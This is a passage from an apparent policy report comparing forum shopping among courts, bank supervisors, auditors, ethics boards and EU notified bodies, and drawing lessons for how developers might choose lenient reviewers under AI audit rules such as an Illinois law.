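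The judges of the Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo and Lubbock, met on March 27, 2024, and the consensus was to make no changes in response to the Judicial Conference's policy, according to Daily Journal's *Texas judges reject US Courts’ anti-judge-shopping guidelines* (2024). A year earlier, the district's chief judge had acknowledged the public perception of judge shopping but said that assigning all civil cases at random across the district would create logistical problems, according to a letter published by Senate Democrats. Widely separated courthouses do make random assignment harder, but the policy covered only a small class of cases. Other Texas districts with single-judge divisions did not answer when CNN asked whether they would change their rules, according to WHDH's *Texas federal court district rebuffs effort to curb judge shopping tactic*.

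The Northern District of Texas still assigned cases by division in September 2026. In KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026), New York Times reporter Mattathias Schwartz said that litigants in some divisions know in advance exactly who will hear their case. He said the Justice Department, which had objected to this when Texas was suing it, now files there too. In the fall, the Federal Trade Commission sued a transgender health organization in a Texas district, and Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate* reported new complaints about judge shopping.

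Daniel and Alex Klerman measured forum shopping and judge shopping in challenges to immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), they found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both choose favorable courts, but only conservative plaintiffs choose individual judges. This may be because liberal plaintiffs have fewer single-judge divisions with sympathetic judges to choose from. Limited evidence suggests that neither the Conference's policy nor a 2025 Supreme Court ruling against nationwide injunctions had reduced either kind of shopping. The Klermans recommend assigning cases of national importance at random among judges across the country.

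Congress could require random assignment. The Fair Courts Act of 2023 would have capped any judge's chance of getting a given case at 25 percent. A Republican senator introduced another bill in 2026, but Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* reported that court observers doubted it would make much difference. Random assignment worked in Waco because the chief judge could order it for the whole district and did. The Judicial Conference could only recommend it, and the court with the best-known problem refused to adopt it.

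### Large bankruptcies

A large company that files for bankruptcy can usually choose among several courts, since it may file where it is incorporated, where it has its main business or assets, or where an affiliate has already filed. Klerman and Reilly include Delaware's bankruptcy court among their examples of forum selling. They draw on the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who argues that competition for big cases has corrupted the bankruptcy courts. Todd Zywicki, another law professor, disagrees and thinks such competition can be good or bad depending on the institutions and incentives around it.

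Bankruptcy is closer to AI approval than a patent suit is, because the company asks the court for permission to carry out a plan. Creditors can object to the plan or to the choice of court, but the company chooses first. Bankruptcy judges may also have more reason than other federal judges to want cases. They serve renewable fourteen-year terms, and Gugliuzza and Anderson suggest that hopes of reappointment or later earnings may influence them more.

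### The defense of plaintiffs' choice

Some patent lawyers admire Albright. One told IPWatchdog's *As Judge Albright Prepares to Leave the Bench* (2026) that Albright never forgot what it was like to be trial counsel and tried to reach legally correct results. A commentator quoted by Legal Newsline said that defense lawyers also value judges with long patent experience. Random assignment sent patent cases to less experienced judges as well. When it began, some judges in the Western District had not received a patent case in five years, according to Lex Machina. In a later version of their study, Ganglmair and colleagues describe the change as a move from fast decisions by a possibly biased expert to slower decisions by less specialized, possibly less biased judges.

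This is a good argument for having expert judges, but a weaker one for letting the plaintiff pick among them. A court could assign each patent case at random to one of a panel of experienced judges. The two sides could also agree on a judge they both valued. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* proposes giving each side some say in the choice, on the ground that judge shopping is too useful to litigants to disappear. Gugliuzza and Anderson suggest creating a specialized patent trial court alongside the ordinary ones and giving defendants the right to move a case out of it.

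It is also hard for a court to stay fast once everyone files there. A lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) said that trial dates in the Eastern District, once dependable, had become uncertain. Albright stepped down at the end of August 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Albright Leaves Hundreds of Cases for Busy Colleagues to Finish* describes the backlog he left to his fellow judges. A fast AI reviewer could slow down too if developers from many countries applied to it.

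### Differences between plaintiffs and developers

When a plaintiff chooses a court, the defendant has good reason to object and can dispute the court's jurisdiction, ask for a transfer or appeal. Several of Albright's refusals to transfer cases came before a higher court because defendants had asked for transfers. A developer seeking approval usually faces no opponent, since the people its system will affect have no say in the choice of reviewer. In this respect, the evidence from courts probably understates the risk of forum shopping in AI oversight.

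In other ways, the comparison with courts may overstate the risk of forum shopping in AI oversight. Lawyers can study a judge's published rulings for years before they file, while most AI reviewers have decided few cases and publish little about them. Choosing Waco was also easy for a patent owner whose target already had an office in Austin, whereas a developer might have to set up a business in another country. Much of Waco's appeal was that filing there pressured the other side to settle. A developer can't gain from that pressure because it needs the reviewer to decide in its favor.

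A plaintiff who loses a case generally can't bring the same claim against the same defendant in another court. The patent data therefore show how strongly applicants respond to being able to choose a judge before any decision, but not how often they would try again after a refusal.

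## Choosing the supervisor in American banking

Unlike a losing plaintiff, an American bank can sometimes switch supervisors when its current one is about to downgrade it. Examiners visit each bank repeatedly and grade it on a common scale, so researchers can compare its grades before and after a switch.

### How a charter determines the supervisor

A bank needs a charter, which is a license to operate, from either the federal government or a state. National banks get theirs from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which also supervises them. A state bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at all of these banks. Thrifts, which are savings institutions that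 mostly make home loans, had a separate supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), until the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

| Type of bank | State supervisor | Federal supervisor | Who charges supervision fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| National bank | None | OCC | OCC |
| State bank in the Federal Reserve System | State banking department | Federal Reserve | The state, in most states |
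| Other state bank | State banking department | FDIC | The state, in most states |
| Federal thrift (before the reforms) | None | OTS | OTS |

Fees from national banks pay for nearly all of the OCC's budget, according to *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014). Many states advertise lower fees as an advantage of their own charters. A supervisor can lose a lot of money when a large bank leaves, and *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) gives two examples. Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995, which cost the OCC 2 percent of its budget. Its successor, J. P. Morgan Chase, returned to a national charter after another merger in 2004, and New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue. Federal judges who practice forum selling have no such direct financial stake.

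Examiners grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on six features whose initials spell CAMELS: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They then give it an overall grade on the same scale. Supervisors consider a bank with an overall grade of 1 or 2 fundamentally sound. A bank with a 3 faces more frequent examinations, often pays higher fees, and usually has to accept an informal corrective agreement. A bank with a 4 or 5 can expect formal orders. The line between 2 and 3 therefore matters most to a bank's profits, and a bank that narrowly misses a 2 has the most to gain from a more lenient examiner.

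To change charters, a bank needs the approval of the new chartering authority but not the consent of its current supervisor. The new authority should turn away banks it considers unsound. Rosen counts 2,298 changes of federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003, and about 11 percent of banks changed at least once. A third of the changes followed mergers, when banks with different supervisors often had to settle on one.

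### Two examiners for the same bank

Better ratings at state banks than at national banks could mean that state supervisors are more lenient or that sounder banks prefer state charters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) separates these explanations by studying banks that have both kinds of examiner. Under the 1994 Riegle Act and later rules, state and federal examiners take turns at many state banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months, because Congress wanted to spare these banks two examinations a year. The schedule doesn't depend on a bank's health, so neither examiner should find the same bank in worse shape on average. A consistent difference in their grades should therefore come from the examiners. Regulators could rotate reviewers of AI systems in the same way to measure how lenient they are.

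Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners upgraded banks more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. The gap was widest for the management grade, which leaves the most room for judgment. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners' turn, so banks may have been adjusting their books in advance for the tougher examiner. If so, the true gap in leniency is larger than the measured one.

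Agarwal and colleagues think it unlikely that lenient and strict examiners complemented each other, with state examiners, for example, doing a quick check and leaving the thorough one to federal colleagues. State examiners actively reversed federal downgrades, and the gap widened when the local economy was weak, which is when a thorough examination matters most. Before the Riegle Act, state and federal supervisors both oversaw a bank in every period. The researchers find that alternating between them was considerably more lenient than having the tougher supervisor present every time.

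States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures and more banks unable to repay government rescue money after the 2008 crisis. The government also took larger losses on the assets of failed banks in those states. Among individual banks, a wider gap between state and federal grades predicted later failure. These links don't prove that leniency caused the failures, since a weak local economy could make examiners more forgiving and also make banks more fragile.

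The study found that leniency was mainly due to the local economy. State supervisors were softer where unemployment was high, apparently because they worried that a crackdown would hurt local borrowers and jobs. They were also softer where they lacked money and skilled staff. The study found no support for corruption as a cause, including examiners going easy on banks that might later hire them. An AI agency short of engineers could be lenient for similar reasons, even if it had no wish to attract developers.

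The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (2012), the state supervisors' professional association, objected to an earlier version of the study in a letter to the researchers. It pointed out that the study's opening example, the failure of Washington Mutual, involved no state supervisor. It also disputed that state and federal examinations are separate, since state and federal staff share information, often attend the same meetings with a bank's managers, and discuss ratings before either side issues one. This cooperation is a fair objection to any claim that the two grades are independent. But it should make the grades more alike, so it doesn't easily explain why federal examiners downgrade so much more often.

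The association also rejected what it saw as an assumption that the harsher grade must be right. It argued that examiners have to use judgment and that a state examiner may understand local conditions better than a federal one. The later failures of banks on which examiners disagreed give some support to the harsher grades, though a strict examiner can also be wrong about a bank that survives. The association also used the study's own data to point out that the FDIC was more likely than the state both to downgrade and to upgrade banks that alternate between the two, which made up 86 percent of the observations. This suggests that the FDIC changes ratings more readily, as well as being stricter. The 2013 version of the study still reports that state supervisors upgraded banks more often overall.

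Federal supervisors disagreed too. The letter describes a November 2008 meeting where the FDIC's board considered rescuing Citigroup. Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chairman, asked why the OCC still graded the bank's liquidity at 3 when the agency might have to close Citigroup's national banks for lack of funds. John Dugan, the OCC's head, replied that the grade took into account the rescue the board was about to approve. Bair said the FDIC didn't grade other banks that way.

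Banks can't choose which examiner's turn comes next, so the rotation results show that supervisors differ in leniency but not that banks shop for it. The researchers also report that banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to the gap in leniency between its examiners and federal ones. But a bank has many other reasons to prefer one state to another, and the better evidence on shopping comes from banks that changed charters.

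### Ratings after a switch

Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, studied examinations of small and medium-sized banks from 1993 to 2012. Among banks graded 3, about a third of those that kept their charters got a better grade at the next examination, compared with about two thirds of the national banks and half of the state banks that switched charters. The difference was even larger among banks graded 4 or 5, although few of those switched.

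Ratings could also improve after a switch for reasons other than leniency. New supervisors can be expected to reject the weakest applicants, so the banks that manage to switch may be the ones already recovering. Supervisors may also weigh strengths and weaknesses differently, which would lead banks to move to supervisors whose methods suit them. Or a new examiner may know less about a bank and give it a typical rating, which is a 2. That would help a bank rated 3 but hurt one rated 1, and state banks rated 1 were in fact much less likely to keep that rating if they switched.

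Rezende tried to separate the effect of switching on a bank's rating from existing differences between banks that switch and banks that don't. This required an instrument, something that affects whether a bank switches but has no other effect on its rating. Rezende used fees, but not the actual ones, because supervisors often charge badly rated banks more. The instrument was instead based on what each bank would have paid under each charter if fees depended only on its size.

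Under New York's 2012 fee schedule, a state bank with just under $50 million in assets owed about $13,000 a year, while one just over that size owed about $37,000. The OCC charged national banks of that size about $31,000, so a state charter was cheaper just below the line and a national charter was cheaper just above it. Banks just above and just below the line are unlikely to differ much in soundness. If many of them choose their charters partly to save on fees, researchers can compare their later ratings without relying on banks that switched because they expected better ratings.

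Fees influenced the choice. Rezende estimates that a typical widening of the gap between OCC and state fees raised the share of national banks switching to state charters from 1.6 to 2.2 percent a year. Switching then lowered a bank's chance of a rating of 3 or worse to almost zero, from 12 percent for national banks moving to state charters and 14 percent for state banks moving to national charters.

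These effects look too large to take literally. A simpler model without the fees estimated a drop from 12 to 5 percent for national banks and from 13 to 4 percent for state banks. Rezende acknowledges that most of the difference between the two sets of estimates comes from the mathematical form of the model, not from the information in the fees. He also had to apply the states' 2013 fee schedules to all twenty years. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, since both models and the raw figures show an improvement.

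Banks' ratings improved after moves in either direction, which is hard to explain if one side is simply more lenient than the other. The pattern fits better with supervisors treating newcomers more gently than banks they already oversee, as they might if they were competing for business. But Rezende says competition hasn't been proven to be the cause, and two failed banks in his article suggest that gentle treatment can be unintentional. When Vineyard Bank moved to the OCC in 2006, the OCC gave it a rating of 2. An OCC official later said the agency hadn't known about some steps the previous supervisors had taken to deal with the bank's problems.

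The other bank, Silverton, moved to the OCC in August 2007. Examiners had found significant weaknesses before the move, but the OCC kept the previous rating of 2. It completed its first full examination in June 2008, 17 months after the bank's last one, although the rules allowed at most 12. Silverton's rating then fell from 2 to 5, and the bank failed in 2009. The Treasury Office of Inspector General blamed the failure mainly on too many commercial real estate loans. The case shows that a new supervisor can give a bank extra time by starting its work over.

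If switching inflates ratings, banks that have switched should fail more often than other banks with the same rating, and they did. Of the banks with a 1 at the end of 2006, those that had switched charters in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012. Of the banks with a 2, those that had switched were about 50 percent more likely to fail. In a broader model that accounted for differences in the banks' finances, 0.27 percent of banks that hadn't recently switched failed each year, compared with 0.74 percent of those that had. When Rezende left ratings out of the model, he could no longer rule out that the two groups were equally safe, so the ratings of banks that switched seem to have understated their risk.

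This doesn't mean that switching made banks fail. Examiners don't design CAMELS ratings to predict failure, and a bank that is about to take more risk may be more likely to switch. But for a supervisor who relies on the rating, a 2 from a bank's new supervisor is still weaker evidence of safety than a 2 from its old one.

### The case for letting banks switch

Rosen views switching more favorably. He compared banks that changed federal supervisors with similar banks that never did, leaving out changes linked to mergers. From the year before a change to five years after it, return on assets rose by about 0.09 percentage points, roughly a tenth of its earlier level. The ratio of capital to assets fell by about 5 percent, which made banks somewhat more fragile, but Rosen concludes that overall their risk of failure didn't rise. The increase in returns came from banks that switched between 1992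 and 2003.

Rosen suggests how banks could benefit from switching supervisors without deceiving anyone. Supervisors are blamed when a bank fails but get little credit when a new product succeeds, and examiners may prefer simple banks because they are easier to check. A bank that wants to do something new and safe may therefore need to leave an overcautious examiner. Some supervisors also allowed activities that others didn't. Chase Manhattan switched supervisors for its Delaware bank in 1990 so that it could sell insurance, and HSBC's American bank switched in 2004 because a different charter made it easier to expand across the country.

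However, higher returns are not clear evidence that the public benefited. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks earn less under tougher examiners, so we would also expect returns to rise when a bank moves to a softer one. The gains came in mostly calm years for banking, when extra risk was less likely to end in failure. Rezende reports that banks that switched after 1991 failed more often in Rosen's data, although neither economist takes this as proof that switching caused the failures. Rezende's own test is a harder test for banks that switched because it covers the crisis years.

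The two articles are partly compatible, because many banks may switch for good reasons and still receive a generous rating when they arrive. Rezende's method depends on this, since it uses banks that moved to save on fees. In that case, banning all switching would stop useful moves, while keeping the old rating until the next full examination would remove much of the advantage for a bank seeking a better one.

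### Countrywide and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Countrywide Financial, a mortgage lender with $195 billion in assets, announced in November 2006 that it would exchange its national bank charter for a federal thrift charter. The OTS would then supervise the whole company, replacing the OCC at the bank and the Federal Reserve at the parent company. Countrywide said it wanted a single supervisor with a focus on housing.

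Outsiders suggested two other reasons for the move, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). Six weeks earlier, the federal supervisors had issued joint guidelines on lending and disclosure for "alternative" mortgages. Many people in the industry expected the OTS to apply them less strictly than the other agencies, and one thrift executive called the agency "a little more relaxed." The OTS also had stronger legal authority than the OCC to override state laws. If Countrywide moved because of the guidelines, it was forum shopping, since the same text applied under either supervisor, but moving to avoid state laws would be closer to regulatory arbitrage.

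Countrywide became a thrift on March 12, 2007, National Mortgage News reported. By late 2008, critics were blaming the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) for lax oversight of the company. UPI (2008) noted that the agency depended on fees from the firms it supervised and competed with other regulators for the largest ones. By then, the government had seized three of the largest firms under OTS supervision, including Washington Mutual. Scott Polakoff, the agency's deputy director, said the OTS had told Countrywide not to expect easier treatment.

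Countrywide chose a supervisor with a reputation for leniency, but it's harder to show that the choice did much damage. The company was already making risky mortgages under the OCC and the Federal Reserve. Thrifts specialized in home loans, so many would have suffered in a housing crash under any supervisor. Firms were also leaving the OTS as well as joining it, which suggests that leniency wasn't all that mattered to large banks. In 2006 Citigroup decided to move $174 billion from two thrifts into its national bank, and Capital One planned to put most of its retail banking under a national charter.

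### Colonial Bank's last move

Colonial Bank of Montgomery, Alabama, changed its federal supervisor three times in eleven years, moving from the FDIC to the Federal Reserve in 1997, to the OCC in 2003, and back to the FDIC in June 2008. It failed 14 months later. By March 2010 the estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund was $3.8 billion, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Colonial Bank, Montgomery, Alabama* (2010).

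The OCC had given Colonial an overall rating of 2 for years. In March 2008 its examiners found that the bank hadn't fixed problems in a unit that financed mortgage companies, and they began preparing a cease-and-desist order, a formal command to correct unsafe practices. They also planned to downgrade the bank to a 3. Colonial left for a state charter before the OCC had done either. Alabama's banking department approved the charter, and the law gave the FDIC no part in that decision, even though the FDIC would become the bank's federal supervisor.

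The FDIC turned out not to be lenient. Its staff and the state's examiners promptly met with the OCC to hear its concerns, and within three months they lowered the bank's rating to 3. An informal agreement followed in December, then a rating of 4 and a cease-and-desist order in June 2009. The inspector general concluded that, "in broad terms," the change of charter didn't appear to have significantly delayed effective action, but that it could have if the agencies hadn't cooperated. The OCC thought the change had caused a delay.

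The OCC's view seems stronger on the mortgage unit than the inspector general allowed. The OCC's draft order covered the unit in detail, including the reliability of its data. The FDIC reviewed the unit soon after taking over but did not issue its first formal order until a year after Colonial had left the OCC. The unit's assets grew from $3.3 billion at the end of 2007 to $5.2 billion in June 2009. The FDIC later estimated that the unit had lost about $1.7 billion in a suspected fraud involving its largest customer. An earlier order might have limited those losses, though it might also have missed the fraud.

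Colonial's other large losses came mainly from construction loans and mortgage securities. The bank had built up both while the OCC supervised it and rated it a 2, so a ban on the final switch would not have saved it. The inspector general thought earlier action on the construction loans might have reduced the cost.

### Restrictions on switching after the crisis

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, concluded in 2011 that the government had let firms choose their regulators in "a race to the weakest supervisor." It also concluded that supervisors often failed to use their ample powers, including at Citigroup, so forum shopping was one part of a wider failure of supervision.

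By then the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and transferred supervision of federal thrifts to the OCC. The OTS had told Congress that plans to eliminate the thrift charter and merge the agencies did not address real problems and would do nothing to prevent a future crisis. Congress kept the charter, but a national bank that converts to a federal thrift, as Countrywide did, now stays under the OCC.

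Banks can still switch between national and state charters, but section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act restricts those moves. In the *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012), the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the state supervisors' association explain the rules. A bank generally can't convert while it is under a formal enforcement order or an informal agreement about a significant problem. It can get an exception only if the new federal supervisor proposes a plan to deal with the problem and the supervisor that took the action doesn't object within 30 days. The agencies expect exceptions to be rare. If a bank gets one, its new supervisor keeps the old ratings and corrective programs in place.

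Section 612 also requires every bank that applies to convert to send a copy of its application to both its current and its prospective federal supervisor. The current supervisor must tell the prospective one about any proceedings that it thinks will soon lead to an order or agreement, and give it access to the relevant files. With that information, Vineyard's new supervisor might have given the bank a lower grade.

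Colonial would have escaped the ban, because the OCC had only drafted its order. The duty to share information would have applied, but the OCC and the FDIC shared information anyway. A policy statement that the federal supervisors adopted in 2009 goes further, covering banks with poor ratings and banks whose supervisors are only considering action, and giving the FDIC a role in reviewing conversions. Section 612 also does not cover state banks that join or leave the Federal Reserve System, which changes their federal supervisor but not their charter. Because the ban starts with an order or agreement, a bank that expects one has a reason to convert before then.

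Evidence on whether section 612 worked is scarce. Rezende's data end in 2012, the year the agencies explained how they would apply the section. CAMELS ratings are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether banks rated 3 still get better ratings after switching. If a bank drops its plan to switch after an informal conversation, there is no public refusal to count. Even a clear drop in conversions by troubled banks would be hard to interpret, because fewer banks were in trouble after the crisis.

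### Crypto firms and national trust charters

Complaints about lenient bank supervisors have often focused on the states or the OTS. In a dispute that began in 2025, critics instead accused the OCC of offering cryptocurrency firms an easier route. The firms wanted national trust charters, which are for companies that hold and manage customers' assets. A national trust bank usually has no insured deposits and doesn't make ordinary bank loans. Its parent company can often avoid the Federal Reserve supervision that applies to the owner of a full bank.

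In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved five of these charters. BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos were converting from state trust charters, while Circle and Ripple were setting up new trust banks. For a crypto firm, a national charter can replace many state licenses and gives it one main supervisor. The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, argued that new entrants benefit consumers and competition in banking. Supporters add that federal examiners will now examine businesses that were previously under differing state rules.

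Banking trade groups had asked the OCC to delay its decisions, arguing that the firms planned little traditional trust business and would use the charter to offer bank-like services without meeting all of a bank's obligations. The groups' members compete with crypto firms, so they have a commercial reason to object, while the OCC gains a fee-paying institution when it approves a charter.

The two sides mostly disagree about which rules should apply, so much of the dispute concerns regulatory arbitrage. Whether the OCC also applies comparable rules more leniently than the states do is a separate question. Answering it would require something like the bank rotation, with state and federal examiners judging the same crypto firm.

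## Reviewers paid by the applicant

Bank supervisors depend on fees, but an examiner who downgrades a bank still draws the same salary. A private auditor that reports a client's violations may lose business from that client and from other firms that hear about the report. An applicant that can choose its reviewer benefits from existing leniency, but if it also pays the reviewer, even reviewers who were once equally strict have a reason to become lenient.

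Suppose a favorable report keeps a client worth $1 million in future profit. An auditor caught filing a false report loses its license, which is worth $10 million. If the regulator catches 5 percent of false reports, a false report costs the auditor $500,000 on average, so lying pays. The regulator could make lying unprofitable by catching 20 percent of false reports, which raises the average cost to $2 million. It could also stop clients from choosing their auditors. The auditor would then have no future business to protect, so a 5 percent risk of losing its license would deter it, unless the client paid a bribe.

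### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a change of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times to measure pollution and sent a report to the state's pollution control board.

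The old system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, could take on at most 15 plants a year, and risked losing their certificates for false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

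The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. About half the plants stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
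- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely put pollution below the legal limit 29 percent of the time. Many of these readings fell just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than high or suspiciously low ones. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they too reported more violations at the plants where the new incentives applied, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the result.

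About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the board saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up. The estimated drop in average pollution also partly reflects a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

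The experiment can't show how much random assignment contributed on its own, because every plant in the reformed system got all the reforms together. Some evidence suggests that other parts mattered. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling during the first year. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants outside the scheme. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

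The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. A randomly assigned auditor still has a reason to skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. If the fee were higher but nobody checked the work, the auditor could keep the money and still skip the measurements. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some rechecking. A government that copied only the random assignment would be relying on an untested policy.

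It would also need a source of money. The researchers raised the funds for the central pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test how plants would respond to a compulsory charge. For AI, rechecking audits may be harder than paying for them. While a second engineer can measure the same chimney, a second auditor might have to repeat weeks of tests on a model that the developer has since changed.

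### Research ethics boards

In the United States, many medical studies on people can't start without approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants. Universities and hospitals run some of these boards, and commercial boards review studies for a fee. Because they can block a study before it starts, these boards resemble a body that approves AI systems more closely than pollution auditors do.

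The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested the boards in *Human Subjects Research* (2009). Its investigators invented a company, a researcher and a gel that surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen to reduce scarring. They sent the study plan to three boards. Two refused it, and a member of one called it the riskiest thing they had seen on that board. The third, a commercial board in Colorado called Coast IRB, approved it unanimously.

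Coast called the test a fraud against the company. It stopped approving new studies after a government inspection and closed later in 2009. The test gives unusually good evidence that reviewers can differ on the same file. But it covered only three boards, so it can't show how common lenient ones are. It also doesn't show that fees caused Coast's decision, since a careless board with no commercial interest could have missed the same faults.

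GAO's applicant was fictitious, so the test didn't show how often real researchers shop for approval either. Earlier, in 1998, the health department's inspector general had reported a few cases in which researchers or companies, unhappy with one board, moved to another that didn't know about the first. In 2002 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on requiring applicants to disclose earlier board reviews. It withdrew the proposal in January 2006, concluding that shopping either didn't happen or wasn't enough of a problem to justify a new rule.

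That conclusion was weaker than it may appear, because without disclosure neither the boards nor the FDA could reliably count repeat applications. The agency still had some reason for caution, since a researcher may change boards because the first is slow, and a second board may learn little from a refusal that concerned one hospital's facilities. GAO's test three years later showed that an applicant could benefit from moving to another board, but it did not show that many applicants did so.

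Later rules dealt with a different problem, the delays and conflicting demands that arose because a study at twenty hospitals could need approval from twenty boards. In January 2018, the National Institutes of Health began requiring a single board for most of the multi-site studies it funds. A wider requirement took effect in January 2020 for most federally funded research conducted at more than one American institution.

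Under the earlier arrangement, a hospital's board could keep the study out of that hospital by refusing it. With a single board, one approval covers every site, so the choice of board matters more. The wider rule limits that choice by having the federal agency funding the study either name the board or approve the one the lead institution proposes. An AI rule that replaced many approvals with one would need a similar limit, or the developer would choose the most lenient reviewer for everyone.

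Commercial boards' share of reviews of research on investigational drugs rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). That growth may reflect faster reviews or better coordination of large studies, not leniency. But GAO found that federal agencies inspect relatively few boards and had not worked out how to measure whether boards protect participants.

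### Notified bodies for medical devices

Notified bodies, which also have a role in AI approval, have certified medical devices in Europe since the 1990s. A manufacturer can choose and pay a notified body in any EU country, and one certificate lets it sell the device throughout the Union.

*How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (Cohen, 2012) describes how reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tested this system in 2012 by posing as the makers of a metal hip implant that didn't exist. Its design resembled one that a manufacturer had recalled in 2010 after many failures, but a Czech notified body was still willing to pass it. A representative of a Slovak body told the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. The investigation ended before any body issued a certificate.

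A real scandal had already damaged confidence in the system. In March 2010, French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse, a breast-implant manufacturer, was using cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. About 300,000 women or more worldwide had received its implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It always gave notice of its visits, and the manufacturer hid the industrial silicone before they took place.

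TÜV Rheinland said the manufacturer had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices themselves, though they had to act on signs that a device might not meet the rules. A Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The case is better evidence of weak inspection than of forum shopping, because a manufacturer can hide silicone from even a strict inspector who announces the visit. But notified bodies that compete for clients have little reason to make voluntary surprise visits if their rivals don't.

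In 2013 the European Commission called for unannounced inspections and introduced joint assessments for approving notified bodies. Before then, each country judged its own. Experts from the Commission and other EU countries now take part, which makes it harder for a country to keep a lenient body in business. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2018. Some may have left because they failed the assessments, and others because the work had become too expensive, so the drop doesn't measure how many were lax.

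The EU's 2017 medical device law also made it harder for manufacturers to move between notified bodies. They can't apply to two at once for the same assessment, and they must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. These rules target repeat applications directly, while joint assessments are meant to raise the standard of the most lenient body.

Stricter oversight reduced the system's capacity. According to the European Commission, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new law by October 2022 and issued 1,990 certificates. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028 to move many existing devices to the new rules, partly to avoid shortages. A country that closes lenient AI reviewers without funding others could create a similar backlog, which would delay safe products too.

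### Credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that ratings can become inflated even if every agency is honest. In its model, agencies make unbiased errors, and the issuer sees several ratings before publishing the best one. The more complex the asset, the more the ratings differ and the more the issuer gains by choosing. Investors who don't allow for the unpublished ratings pay too much. Being paid by the issuer can also bias an agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A developer that hires several private evaluators to test a complex AI model could benefit both from their bias and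 from choosing among their results, if it needed to publish only one.

### The Illinois audit requirement

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of developers of the most capable AI models. The audit requirement covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. From January 1, 2028, each must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's safety and disclosure rules.

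The developer picks the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, such as shares, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have staff or contractors with expertise in the safety of such models, and its report has to explain how it handles conflicts of interest. Even under these rules, the auditor still has an interest in winning next year's contract.

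The table compares these arrangements with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
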